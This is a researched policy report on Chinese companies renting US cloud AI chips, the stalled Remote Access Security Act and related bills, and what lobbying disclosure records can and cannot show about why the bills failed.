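Nobody has measured how much computing power Chinese companies rent. Cloud providers are not required to verify their customers or report them to the government, as the think tank CNAS (2026) noted in June. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their computing power served companies headquartered in China, and none would give a figure.

The most detailed estimate is by Aqib Zakaria, who wrote the ChinaTalk article. Zakaria added up the chips in China and those that Chinese companies could reach remotely:

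| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Remote access supplies about 36% of the total on these figures, making it the largest source. If the central estimates for the other three sources are right, its share could be between a quarter and a half, given the estimated range for remote access.

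Zakaria calculated the remote figure with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value from a plausible range for each uncertain quantity and adds up the values. The inputs included Chinese companies' clusters in South-East Asia and estimates for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and other reports. The largest uncertainty was a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. Zakaria then scaled up the result to allow for undiscovered rentals.

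That multiplier is a judgement, since there is no list of undiscovered rentals to check it against. The simulation combines Zakaria's assumptions but doesn't test whether they are right. Zakaria calls the remote figure "the mother of all uncertainties". A single case can move such figures a lot. The central smuggling estimate for 2025, from a similar simulation, rose from 240,000 to 312,000 on news that prosecutors had accused executives of the server maker Supermicro of diverting chips to China.

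Chinese companies can probably use the remote chips for large-scale training, though Zakaria doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. During training, nearly all the traffic runs between chips inside the data centre, and the customer mostly needs a good connection to upload the data and download the model. Carnegie has also reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their models in South-East Asia.

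In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino estimated how many chips China's AI systems would need for the work they do. Corvino put the minimum at 558,000 H100-equivalents and, assuming that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, arrived at a total of 2.8 million. This matches Zakaria's total, but the match could easily be a coincidence, because assuming 10% would give 5.6 million and assuming 30% would give 1.9 million. Corvino's method also does not separate rented chips from owned ones, so it cannot be used to check the rental figure.

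King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead set upper and lower limits. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left 16 million, and also removing the chips that American AI developers use left 11 million. After adjusting for smaller buyers, King concluded that about 9 million were available for rent. Chinese companies could reach that limit only by renting all of them.

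King's lower figure, 670,000, comes from press reports of actual Chinese rentals, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it. Zakaria's estimate of a million relies on much the same reporting, so a false report or a cancelled project could inflate both figures. The three deals in the earlier table add up to only about 133,000 H100-equivalents, and the largest was still a plan in March 2026. There is good evidence for the rental of tens of thousands of advanced chips, and a total in the high hundreds of thousands is plausible, but the evidence is not enough to calculate a precise share of China's computing power.

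Rental may also be larger than smuggling, although the ranges overlap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Malaysia is a centre for both rental and smuggling, which makes them easy to confuse. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch considers consistent with smuggling. Servers that moved on to China could no longer be rented in Malaysia. Zakaria's total for China includes offshore rental, but Epoch AI's figures for chips owned by Chinese companies do not.

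### Military use

The large renters in these reports are commercial companies, and no document or press report described here shows the Chinese armed forces renting a controlled AI chip. The closest case is USTC, which the US government put on the Entity List in May 2024 over quantum computing work with possible military uses, about a month after the Hefei company supplied the university's servers. But the tender did not include a purpose for the servers.

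China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), may have benefited from rented chips indirectly. Researchers at the Emerging Technology Observatory studied PLA procurement documents and found, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, that the PLA was using AI models from commercial Chinese developers. If a developer trained one of those models on rented chips, the rental helped the military even if the PLA rented no chips itself. Establishing this would require identifying a model that the PLA uses and finding out where its developer trained it. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models abroad, but Chinese developers also have chips at home.

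The lack of a documented military rental is weak evidence that none happened. Corvino notes that military use of AI leaves "essentially no public trace". An army that wanted to rent chips discreetly could also use an intermediary, as Shenzhen University did for a $28,000 account.

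## The bills and where each one stopped

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence before a Chinese company could rent a chip it is barred from buying. The act itself would not ban any rentals. The House passed one version in September 2024 and another in January 2026. Both went to the Senate Banking Committee, and neither has any recorded action since.

### A power to require licences

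The version the House passed in 2026, the *Remote Access Security Act* (H.R. 2683), defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction, through a network, from a location other than the item's. The use counts only if the Commerce Secretary determines that it "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

The access must also be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent", the usual legal terms for degrees of fault. The wording is awkward because these terms describe the foreign customer's access, while the drafters were probably thinking of careless providers. Under a further provision, the definition does not lower the state of mind that prosecutors must prove in criminal cases, so the bill would not make carelessness alone a crime.

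Most of the rest of H.R. 2683 would add remote access to the places where ECRA refers to the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. The additions are in nine sections, which cover general policy, the President's authority, licensing, penalties and enforcement, among other things. ECRA already directs the President to control exports, and the bill would extend that instruction to remote access. But the President would have nothing to control until the Secretary finds a serious risk, because nothing meets the definition before then. The changes to the penalties section would let BIS bar an offender from using or providing remote access, as it can now bar an offender from exporting.

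If Congress had enacted H.R. 2683 in early 2026, while the Shanghai company was renting its server in Malaysia, the rental would have stayed legal until the Secretary made the finding about risk and BIS wrote a regulation stating which chips, customers and places needed a licence. The department would also have had to keep the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees informed about the risk, the method and the likely effect on the US economy, but it would not have needed their approval. After these steps, the rental would have required a licence, which BIS could still have granted.

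The bill would let an administration restrict remote access to chips, but one that preferred to allow rentals could leave the power unused, much as the Trump administration chose not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Supporters often described the bill as a ban. Rep. Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who wrote it, told the House in 2024 that once it became law "all exports of chips, including through the cloud, will be prohibited". The advocacy group FDD Action wrote in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that under the bill, foreign adversaries "can no longer reach" controlled American technology. Rep. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, was more accurate in the 2026 debate, saying it gave every administration "the authority and flexibility" to restrict access.

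### How the versions differ

The *Remote Access Security Act* has kept its name since 2024, but its contents have changed a good deal. The table compares the 2024 House bill (H.R. 8152), the version Lawler reintroduced in 2025, the text the House passed in 2026, and the 2025 Senate bill (S. 3519).

| | H.R. 8152, passed by the House in 2024 | H.R. 2683 as introduced in 2025 | H.R. 2683, passed by the House in 2026 | S. 3519, introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
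|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Those on the Commerce Control List | Anything under US jurisdiction | Anything under US jurisdiction | Those on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Any foreign person | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Type of access | Any network connection | Any network connection, plus other forms that Commerce may add | Any network connection | Infrastructure rental (IaaS) only |
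| Risk test | Use "may pose a serious risk" | None | Secretary finds that use "could pose a serious risk" | Secretary finds that use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| Expiry | None | None | None | After 10 years |

The Commerce Control List is the BIS list of items sensitive enough to need their own entries, including advanced AI chips. US jurisdiction extends much further, to ordinary goods that companies can ship to most places without a licence. As Lawler introduced it in 2025, H.R. 2683 defined remote access so broadly that it would have covered someone in France opening a file on an American-made office server in Germany. The definition would not have prevented BIS from regulating that, though BIS would have had no reason to. The House added the serious-risk test before passing the bill.

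H.R. 8152 also gave examples of serious risk, including training an AI model that could make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, find and exploit software weaknesses automatically, or evade human control by deception. It also listed using a quantum computer for cyberattacks and gaining access to hacking tools. The House left all the examples out of the 2026 version, which gives the Secretary more room to decide.

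S. 3519 includes similar examples and surveillance designed to undermine human rights, but it would be the hardest version for BIS to use. "Could pose" lets the Secretary act on a forecast, while S. 3519's "has demonstrated" seems to require evidence that the danger has already appeared. BIS might struggle to meet that test if a Chinese company were renting chips to train a shopping assistant or a translation model. Because "such as" precedes the examples, the Secretary could rely on other risks, but would apparently still have to show that the use of the chips had demonstrated them.

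The sponsors' description makes the bill's standard sound easier to meet. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the Office of Senator Dave McCormick gave the example of a Chinese firm renting a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data centre. It said Commerce could require a licence if the department determined that the access "is a risk to U.S. national security". ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia fits the example well, but S. 3519 might not have covered it without evidence of a dangerous use.

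The limit to IaaS would also leave out access to finished models through services such as Azure OpenAI. S. 3519 covers only people who connect from outside the United States, but it expressly includes companies anywhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of the four countries, so a Chinese group could not avoid the bill by renting through a Singapore subsidiary.

Within a year, Commerce would have to hold a public meeting with industry and then publish a report on how the law was working, including ways to protect privacy, reduce compliance costs and speed up licensing. Cloud companies had obvious reasons to welcome these provisions, but that doesn't show they asked for them.

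### The first bill, 2024

Lawler introduced H.R. 8152 on 29 April 2024. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it, and supporters revised it before the full House voted. Rep. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, told the House that they had used comments from the Biden administration "to appropriately scope the bill" and had added offensive cyber operations as a concern. He did not describe the administration as opposing the bill.

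The House took up the bill on 9 September 2024 under suspension of the rules, a procedure for measures with broad support. The procedure limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. Nobody spoke against the bill, according to the official transcript in the Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act* (2024). It passed on a voice vote, in which members call out "aye" or "no" and the presiding officer judges the result, so there is no list of who supported or opposed it.

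The bill was part of a larger package on China and national security, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. The next day the Senate received it and sent it to the Banking Committee. That referral is the last event in Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152*, a list of the bill's official actions. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, less than four months later.

A bill left in committee has not been voted down. The chair largely decides which bills a committee considers, and may not take one up because members oppose it, because they want changes or because other work seems more urgent. The official list of actions doesn't show which reason applied. Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, chaired the Banking Committee in 2024, and Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, took over in January 2025, so the two versions passed by the House were left in committee under chairs from different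 parties.

### The second bill, to October 2025

Lawler tried again on 7 April 2025 with H.R. 2683. Rep. Jasmine Crockett of Texas was the leading Democratic sponsor. Two days later the House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 51 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Remote Access Security Act*.

The full House did not vote on the bill until nine months later. The House majority's leaders, who control the schedule, gave no reason for the delay during the January debate. When the AP published its article on 29 October 2025, the bill was still pending and had unanimous committee support.

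### Matching the AP's four attempts

The Associated Press reported four attempts between September 2024 and September 2025 but did not name them. Judging by the dates, H.R. 8152 is very probably the first, because it passed the House in September 2024 and then stalled.

Any others are most likely to be in the annual defence bills. The House passed its version for fiscal 2026 on 10 September 2025, which would fit the timing of the most recent failure the AP reported. Members submit hundreds of amendments to such a bill, and the House Rules Committee excludes many of them before debate begins. An amendment on cloud rental could have failed at that stage without a vote on its merits.

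Lawmakers may also have tried to add such a measure to the fiscal 2025 defence bill. The House had already passed its version in June 2024, so any attempt during the period the AP covered would have had to happen in the Senate or in the final negotiations between the chambers.

| Date | Vehicle | Last step | Documented reason for stopping | How sure is the match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to January 2025 | H.R. 8152 | Referred to Senate Banking Committee, 10 September 2024 | None; it lapsed with that Congress | Inference, strong: the dates fit |
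| Autumn 2024 | Possible addition to the fiscal 2025 defence bill | Not established | None known | Inference, weak: timing only |
| April to October 2025 | H.R. 2683 | Approved by House committee, 51 to 0, on 9 April 2025 | It had not stopped | Inference, weak: still awaiting a House vote |
| September 2025 | Possible amendment to the fiscal 2026 defence bill | Not established | None known | Inference, moderate: the House passed its defence bill that month |

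The AP's count of four failures is hard to reconcile with the third row. If the count includes H.R. 2683, one of the four was a bill that was still pending and passed the House by a huge majority less than eleven weeks later. If not, at least three were amendments or other measures that the AP did not identify.

In the two cases with confirmed congressional histories, no committee or full chamber voted against restricting rental. The unidentified attempts may have gone differently. There is no good evidence that the proposal was voted down four times, though some readers will take "All four times, the proposal failed" to mean that. The sentence may still be a fair summary of attempts that did not become law.

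### The House vote of January 2026

The House returned to H.R. 2683 on 12 January 2026, again under suspension of the rules. Four members spoke, all in favour, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Lawler said that the Chinese Communist Party could still use American technology through the cloud, and Huizenga said, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either."

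Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, supported the bill but spent much of the time criticising Trump for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it. Amo also objected to the administration's looser controls on chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He overstated the bill's requirements when he said it "demands that the administration act".

Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican and a cosponsor, told the House that the definition covered only "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and gave three examples of high-risk use. Both the country limit and the examples come from S. 3519 and are not in the House text. His speech closely follows the press release that McCormick's office had issued in December. Members who relied on his account would have thought they were voting for a narrower power.

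Lawler asked for a recorded vote, and the bill passed by 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting (Congressional Record, 2026). It received 108 more votes than the 261 it needed for a two-thirds majority of those voting.

All 22 opponents were Republicans, including Thomas Massie of Kentucky, Chip Roy of Texas and Lauren Boebert of Colorado. Keith Self of Texas also voted no, although BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists him as a cosponsor. None of the 22 spoke in the debate, so their reasons are not in the transcript.

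### Back to the Senate Banking Committee

The Senate sent H.R. 2683 to the Banking Committee on 13 January. The committee already had S. 3519, which McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced on 17 December 2025 with fellow Republican Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons.

Baker McKenzie thought the House bill was not politically important enough for the Senate to consider "under regular order", with committee work and time for debate. But the firm suggested that the bill's bipartisan support might let it pass by unanimous consent, which avoids a vote if no senator objects. A single objection can force days of debate on a bill that almost every senator supports, and the majority leader would rather use that time for something else.

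Bill trackers and advocacy groups often call S. 3519 the companion of H.R. 2683, which usually means a matching bill in the other chamber, but S. 3519 would grant a much narrower power. If the Senate passed S. 3519 as written, the House would have to vote again. The Senate could instead take up H.R. 2683 and either pass it unchanged or amend it and send it back to the House.

In August 2026, PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed the House bill as in committee. Press coverage of the Commerce Department's rule in November mentioned no Senate vote on the bill.

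### Two proposals to gather information

On 26 June 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), introduced a more modest House bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) by IANS, an Indian news agency.

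Gottheimer said that American companies needed "legal clarity" to make such reports, presumably because privacy law limits what a provider may tell the government about its customers. It is hard to accept the claim in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole* that the bill "seals off" the loophole, because providers could choose not to report and the bill's summary does not include a licence requirement for rental. If a Chinese customer was training an ordinary commercial model, the provider might see nothing suspicious to report. Voluntary reports could still help BIS find customers with military links, and providers would have less reason to oppose this bill than a licensing rule.

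In August, Senators Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced four bills on export controls, Chinese AI and espionage. The China AI Power Report Act, described in IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026), is the most relevant to rental. The act would require the Commerce and State departments to assess China's advanced AI every year for three years, with the first report due within 180 days of enactment. The reports would cover chips, data centres, computing capacity and attempts to evade export controls.

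Private estimates of China's computing power include very uncertain figures for rented chips. An official estimate could be better because the government can demand records that outside researchers cannot see. The reports would be most useful if they counted chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as well as chips inside China, though they would not restrict either.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

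A bill stuck in the Banking Committee could instead pass as part of the defence bill. Senators can add a measure to the defence bill without a committee vote, but they usually want the chair's agreement if the subject belongs to that committee. In December 2025, for example, the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025) reported that the final text of the fiscal 2026 defence bill included Scott's own bill on foreign land purchases near military bases and Senator John Cornyn's bill on American investment in China.

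The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. The Senate passed it as part of its fiscal 2026 defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House first voted down the rule that would have set the terms of debate. It later passed the bill by 216 votes to 212, as Williams reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026).

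On 14 July, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the Senate version. They objected to its cost and to the war with Iran, both unrelated to chips. The vote could have delayed even a popular proposal attached to the bill.

By then senators had chosen which chip measures to attach. *Tech* (2026), a news report on the Office of Senator Jim Banks' website, listed three in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of the bill assemble:

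- The AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored by Banks, an Indiana Republican, would ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and other "countries of concern" for 18 months.
- The MATCH Act would push US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.
- The Chip Security Act would require businesses to track their AI chips abroad, as a way of detecting smuggling.

The list did not include the Remote Access Security Act. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, Commerce would have to certify to Congress, before approving exports of less advanced AI chips, that the exports would not "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties", according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). But as Banks's office describes it, the act would not require a licence for a Shanghai company to rent chips that a Malaysian owner already has.

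In mid-October the Senate was apparently still working from its committee's version, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared with the bill the House had passed. Scott's endorsement of the chip measures on 3 December covered three export-control bills and was, according to Faisal, the last approval needed.

Two days later, Banks made the position less clear by telling a defence conference in California that measures from Senators McCormick, Cotton and Pete Ricketts were "baked into that bill as well". IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) quotes the remark but does not name the measures. McCormick is the main sponsor of S. 3519, so Banks may have meant the Remote Access Security Act. But the July report named three other bills, and Scott reportedly approved three in December, so the Remote Access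 Security Act was more likely outside the package.

### What lapses in January 2027

H.R. 2683, S. 3519, the Cloud Security Act and the Husted-Warner bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts them first, either separately or inside another bill. If the Remote Access Security Act lapses, the House's 369 votes for it will not carry over, and supporters will have to introduce it there a third time.

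The Commerce Department's November rule is a regulation, so it will not lapse with the bills. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar, who had cosponsored H.R. 2683, called the rule "an important step." Some senators may now see less need for the bill, while others may want to pass it to remove any doubt about BIS's authority over rental. Even if H.R. 2683 became law, a later administration could still withdraw the rule.

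## What the lobbying records can and cannot show

The Associated Press used disclosure reports to count more than 100 lobbyists. The reports are good evidence that technology companies and their associations paid people to work on the cloud rental proposals, but they show little about what the lobbyists wanted and almost nothing about whether anyone in Congress listened.

### Who has to file, and what they report

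President Bill Clinton signed the Lobbying Disclosure Act on 19 December 1995. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20* (2015), he asked at the time how to balance citizens' rights against controlling special interests' access to government. The law mostly leaves lobbyists free to lobby but requires them to report it.

A lobbying firm files a separate report for each client, stating its income from that client. A company or trade association with its own lobbyists reports its own lobbying expenses. A person counts as a lobbyist for a client only if they contact officials more than once and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who flies to Washington twice a quarter to see senators would usually not count.

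The official *Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) Reports* website publishes registrations, quarterly activity reports and reports of political contributions. Activity reports are due 20 days after the quarter ends, so reports for July to September 2025 were due nine days before the AP published its article.

For each subject, such as trade or tax, the filer completes a page listing the bills or issues, the chambers and agencies contacted, the lobbyists' names and any recent government jobs they held. The page has no line for whether the client supported or opposed a bill, although the filer may volunteer it. The filer can also write "U.S. Senate" without naming the senator, committee or staff member contacted.

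The filer gives one sum for the whole report, rounded to the nearest $10,000. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, notes that some organisations also include spending that doesn't belong there, such as money for lobbying state governments. Filers can leave out amounts below a threshold that rises with inflation. ProPublica puts it at $3,000 a quarter for a lobbying firm and $13,000 a quarter for an organisation with its own lobbyists.

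### How one association's reports add up

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, lobbied on both House bills. Its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for July to September 2025 has pages for 14 subjects. The trade page lists H.R. 2683 along with tariffs, digital services taxes, the Chip Security Act and several other matters.

ITI listed nine lobbyists on that page, along with both chambers of Congress and eight agencies, including the Commerce Department. These names apply to the whole page, not to individual issues. All nine lobbyists may have pressed senators about H.R. 2683, or one may have mentioned it once to a House office while the other eight worked on tariffs.

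ITI had also listed H.R. 8152, the earlier bill, in its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for October to December 2024, this time beside seven lobbyists. The House had already passed the bill, so lobbying could still have stopped it only in the Senate. But ITI again listed both chambers, because the page covered seven other bills and a long list of trade issues.

Adding the two lists gives 16 lobbyists. Six people are on both, so there are really ten.

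Five quarterly reports cover the AP's period, September 2024 to September 2025. If repeats were not removed, 20 lobbyists who worked on the proposals throughout could account for 100 listings. Even 100 different lobbyists would not necessarily mean a very broad campaign, since a dozen organisations with nine lobbyists each would have more than 100 between them.

The result also depends on which names a researcher counts. Another organisation's *Lobbying Report* (2025), signed by Kevin Richards and covering April to June 2025, names seven lobbyists but lists only two under science and technology, the subject that includes H.R. 2683. A researcher who counts everyone named in a report that mentions the bill would include the other five.

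One bill can appear several times in a single report. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy group that later endorsed the Remote Access Security Act, listed the GAIN AI Act three times in its report for the last quarter of 2025, once by its House number and twice by its Senate number (under banking and under science). The same seven lobbyists appear on both pages, so counting them once per listing would give 21 people instead of seven. The report was also an amended version, and a database search that returned the original too would double the count again.

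Other filing habits make a count too low. Some filers write only "export controls" or "cloud computing" without a bill number. ITI wrote publicly about a Senate amendment on remote access in September 2025 but did not list the amendment's number in its report for that quarter, so a search for the number would miss ITI. The AP may well have dealt with all of these problems, but its article doesn't explain how.

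### Which side the filers took

ITI's letter to congressional leaders is much more informative than its disclosure report. On 8 September 2025, ITI (2025) wrote that the Remote Access Security Act could undermine American AI policy "by harming the competitiveness of U.S. companies". It wanted the proposal "further refined" so that the rules would work in areas such as computing power, quantum information science and malicious cyber activity.

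ITI sent copies to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. It therefore took its objections to the key committee, which no disclosure report could have established.

The letter was critical but mainly asked for a narrower bill. ITI wrote that a version by Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had "some improvements", although it wanted more precise limits. It was harsher about the GAIN AI Act, which it called "overly broad". ITI had 80 member companies and wrote that the letter did not represent the position of any one of them, so the letter is weak evidence of what a company such as Microsoft or Amazon wanted.

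In December 2024, ITI also signed a letter urging the Biden administration to reconsider a draft rule on AI exports (SIIA, 2024). The other signatories were TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Software & Information Industry Association. H.R. 8152 was then waiting in the Senate Banking Committee, but the letter was about the rule. An association could oppose worldwide export controls and still accept a law aimed at Chinese cloud customers.

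Most filings have no such letter to explain them. congress.wiki's *2025 fourth_quarter Filing* reproduces a filing that lists H.R. 2683 among AI bills, executive orders, data centres and the supply of rare earths. The filer might have wanted to stop the bill, add an exemption or keep track of it.

The filings do not show which organisation wanted tighter controls. FDD Action, which supported them, wrote only "all provisions" after the Chip Security Act and the GAIN AI Act, while ITI listed both measures without comment. One of FDD Action's seven lobbyists had worked for McCormick earlier in 2025, so industry was not alone in having close connections to Congress.

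FDD Action's report did not list H.R. 2683. The AP counted only lobbyists for technology companies and their associations, so the AP's figure should not include advocacy groups like FDD Action, but it could include a company that supported the bill. Other supporters became more active after the AP article. In February 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and three other signatories wrote to Senate leaders and to Scott and Warren, asking them to give the bill priority.

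ITI's September letter also helps identify one of the four attempts the AP reported. McCormick and Wyden had offered their proposal as Senate Amendment 3567 to the fiscal 2026 defence bill. This amendment fits the date of the latest failure better than any other known proposal, though the match is an inference.

### Hundreds of millions of dollars

The Associated Press found that US technology and telecoms companies and their associations spent hundreds of millions of dollars over two decades on lobbyists who listed China trade bills "among other issues". The lobbying reports do not divide the money between issues, so they cannot show how much was spent on the China bills.

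The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, is an extreme example. Its report for July to September 2024 gave a single total of $14.75 million for lobbying on issues that included dialysis, insulin prices, a nomination to the African Development Bank and a bill to sanction Chinese military and surveillance companies (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024). The Chamber represents all kinds of business, so its spending may not be in the AP's total, but technology companies fill in the same form.

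A few large companies could run up a large lobbying total without lobbying especially hard on China. Axios' *Tech zeroes in on year-end bills in Q3* (2024) reported that Oracle spent $2.8 million on lobbying in that quarter, Microsoft $2.5 million and Apple $1.9 million. At that rate, the three would spend $576 million in 20 years. If each listed one China trade bill every quarter, an analyst could truthfully report that they had spent more than half a billion dollars on lobbyists who worked on China trade, among other issues.

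Adding reports together can also count the same money twice. If a company pays an outside firm $50,000 to lobby, the firm reports the $50,000 as income and the company includes it in its own expenses.

Dividing the total by the number of bills would not show how much a group spent on each one. FDD Action reported $300,000 for the last quarter of 2025 and named more than 100 bills and resolutions. The average is less than $3,000 each, but its lobbyists surely spent much more time on some than on others.

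The AP's total is still a useful measure of the industry's resources. Companies that keep lobbyists in Washington all year can respond quickly to a bill they dislike. But the total is not the amount they spent against restrictions on China, let alone on the cloud bills.

### The explanations of Wyden and Smith

Two members of Congress told the AP that money was an important reason for the lack of progress. Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked what all the companies had in common and answered, "A big wallet." He said this was "as much as anything" the reason Congress had not done more, which allows for other causes.

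Wyden helped write the McCormick-Wyden amendment and knows far more about such negotiations than an outsider. But sponsors have a reason to blame their opponents' money when a bill fails, since the alternative may be that colleagues thought it badly drafted or unimportant. In the remarks the AP published, Wyden did not identify a senator who had changed position or a meeting that had stopped the proposal.

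Chris Smith, a New Jersey Republican, described how money might influence lawmakers. He said that companies "flood certain members on strategic committees" with money, including donations from political action committees, which collect money for election campaigns, and that those members then find it easier to believe the companies' account. Smith was discussing the failure of his Global Online Freedom Act, a 2006 bill on American companies' role in Chinese surveillance, so his remarks don't directly explain why the cloud bills failed.

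Researchers could test his explanation for the cloud bills by comparing donations to Banking Committee members with their positions on remote access. That would be hard because the committee never voted on either bill the House passed, so most members left no record of a position. Donors also tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, so a correlation would not prove that the money changed anyone's mind.

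### What would show that lobbying stopped a bill

Good evidence would connect a lobbyist's request to a particular decision. For instance, a former Banking Committee aide might say that the chair planned a vote on H.R. 8152 but dropped it after calls from cloud companies. Emails or successive drafts of the defence bill could show that a provision was removed after an industry request. A researcher would also need some reason to think the provision would otherwise have survived.

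Lobbyists' correspondence with members of Congress is hard to get because the Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, not Congress. Reporters can use the act to request the Commerce Department's correspondence with lobbyists, but not a senator's.

The bills' failure is only weak evidence that lobbying mattered, since most bills fail anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that a bill like this has a 90% chance of failing if the lobbying has no effect and a 98% chance if it does. One failure then multiplies the odds that the lobbying mattered by 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09. Four independent failures would multiply them by about 1.4, but four versions of the same proposal are not independent, so the actual multiplier would be smaller.

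Lobbyists may have had more influence on the bills' wording. The House added the serious-risk test to H.R. 2683 before passing it, and the Senate's S. 3519, introduced three months after ITI's letter, is narrower still. ITI wanted limits of this sort.

But H.R. 8152 had already included a risk test in 2024, after its supporters consulted the Biden administration. McCormick and Wyden had also begun narrowing their proposal before ITI wrote its letter. The sponsors may have been answering several critics, or they may have thought a narrow power was better policy.

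### Other reasons the proposals may have stalled

Lack of time is probably the best alternative explanation for the failure of H.R. 8152. The House sent the bill to the Senate less than four months before that Congress ended, with an election in between. Axios reported in October 2024 that lawmakers were unlikely to finish anything except must-pass bills before the new Congress. Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Banking Committee, was also campaigning for re-election in Ohio, where he lost.

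That explanation is weaker for 2025, when supporters had a new two-year Congress and a defence bill to amend. Committee priorities could still have mattered, since the Banking Committee also handles banking and housing. But priorities explain little on their own, because lobbying can help make a bill a low priority.

Senators might also have objected to the breadth of the power. The Carnegie Endowment reported in May 2026 that industry groups and foreign governments were wary of "a sweeping new statutory authority" over an international service. Some supporters wanted the Senate bill, S. 3519, to cover more. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the bill defined cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Disagreement over a bill's scope can delay it even if nearly everyone wants some version of it.

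Concern about a bill's breadth doesn't rule out lobbying as a cause. A senator may worry that a bill is too broad because an association's letter was persuasive, in which case both explanations would be true.

Trade talks with China may have made Republican leaders cautious in 2025. The House did not vote on H.R. 2683 until after Trump's October meeting with Xi, which fits that explanation, but no known document shows the White House asking Congress to wait. The talks also cannot explain the failure in 2024, when Biden was president and his officials had helped revise the bill.

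| Explanation | H.R. 8152, late 2024 | Defence-bill amendment, September 2025 | H.R. 2683 in the Senate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry lobbying | Possible: ITI listed the bill | Possible: ITI criticised the proposal in public | Possible: Carnegie reports industry opposition |
| Lack of time | Strong | Weak | Moderate: a crowded election year |
| Dispute over scope | Possible | Moderate: ITI wanted tighter limits | Strong: the two chambers' texts differ widely |
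| Trade talks with China | Very weak | Possible: the timing fits | Possible, but no direct evidence |

### Three comparisons

The GAIN AI Act is the best evidence that industry could stop a measure like this. When negotiators left it out of the defence bill in December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that Nvidia was close to "a massive lobbying win".

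The GAIN AI Act case involved a company with an obvious interest, a provision that had already passed one chamber, and a decision to remove it. The cloud proposals lack most of these features. Even in the GAIN AI Act case, the Trump administration had its own reason to keep chip sales open, because it had made a revenue deal with Nvidia and AMD in August.

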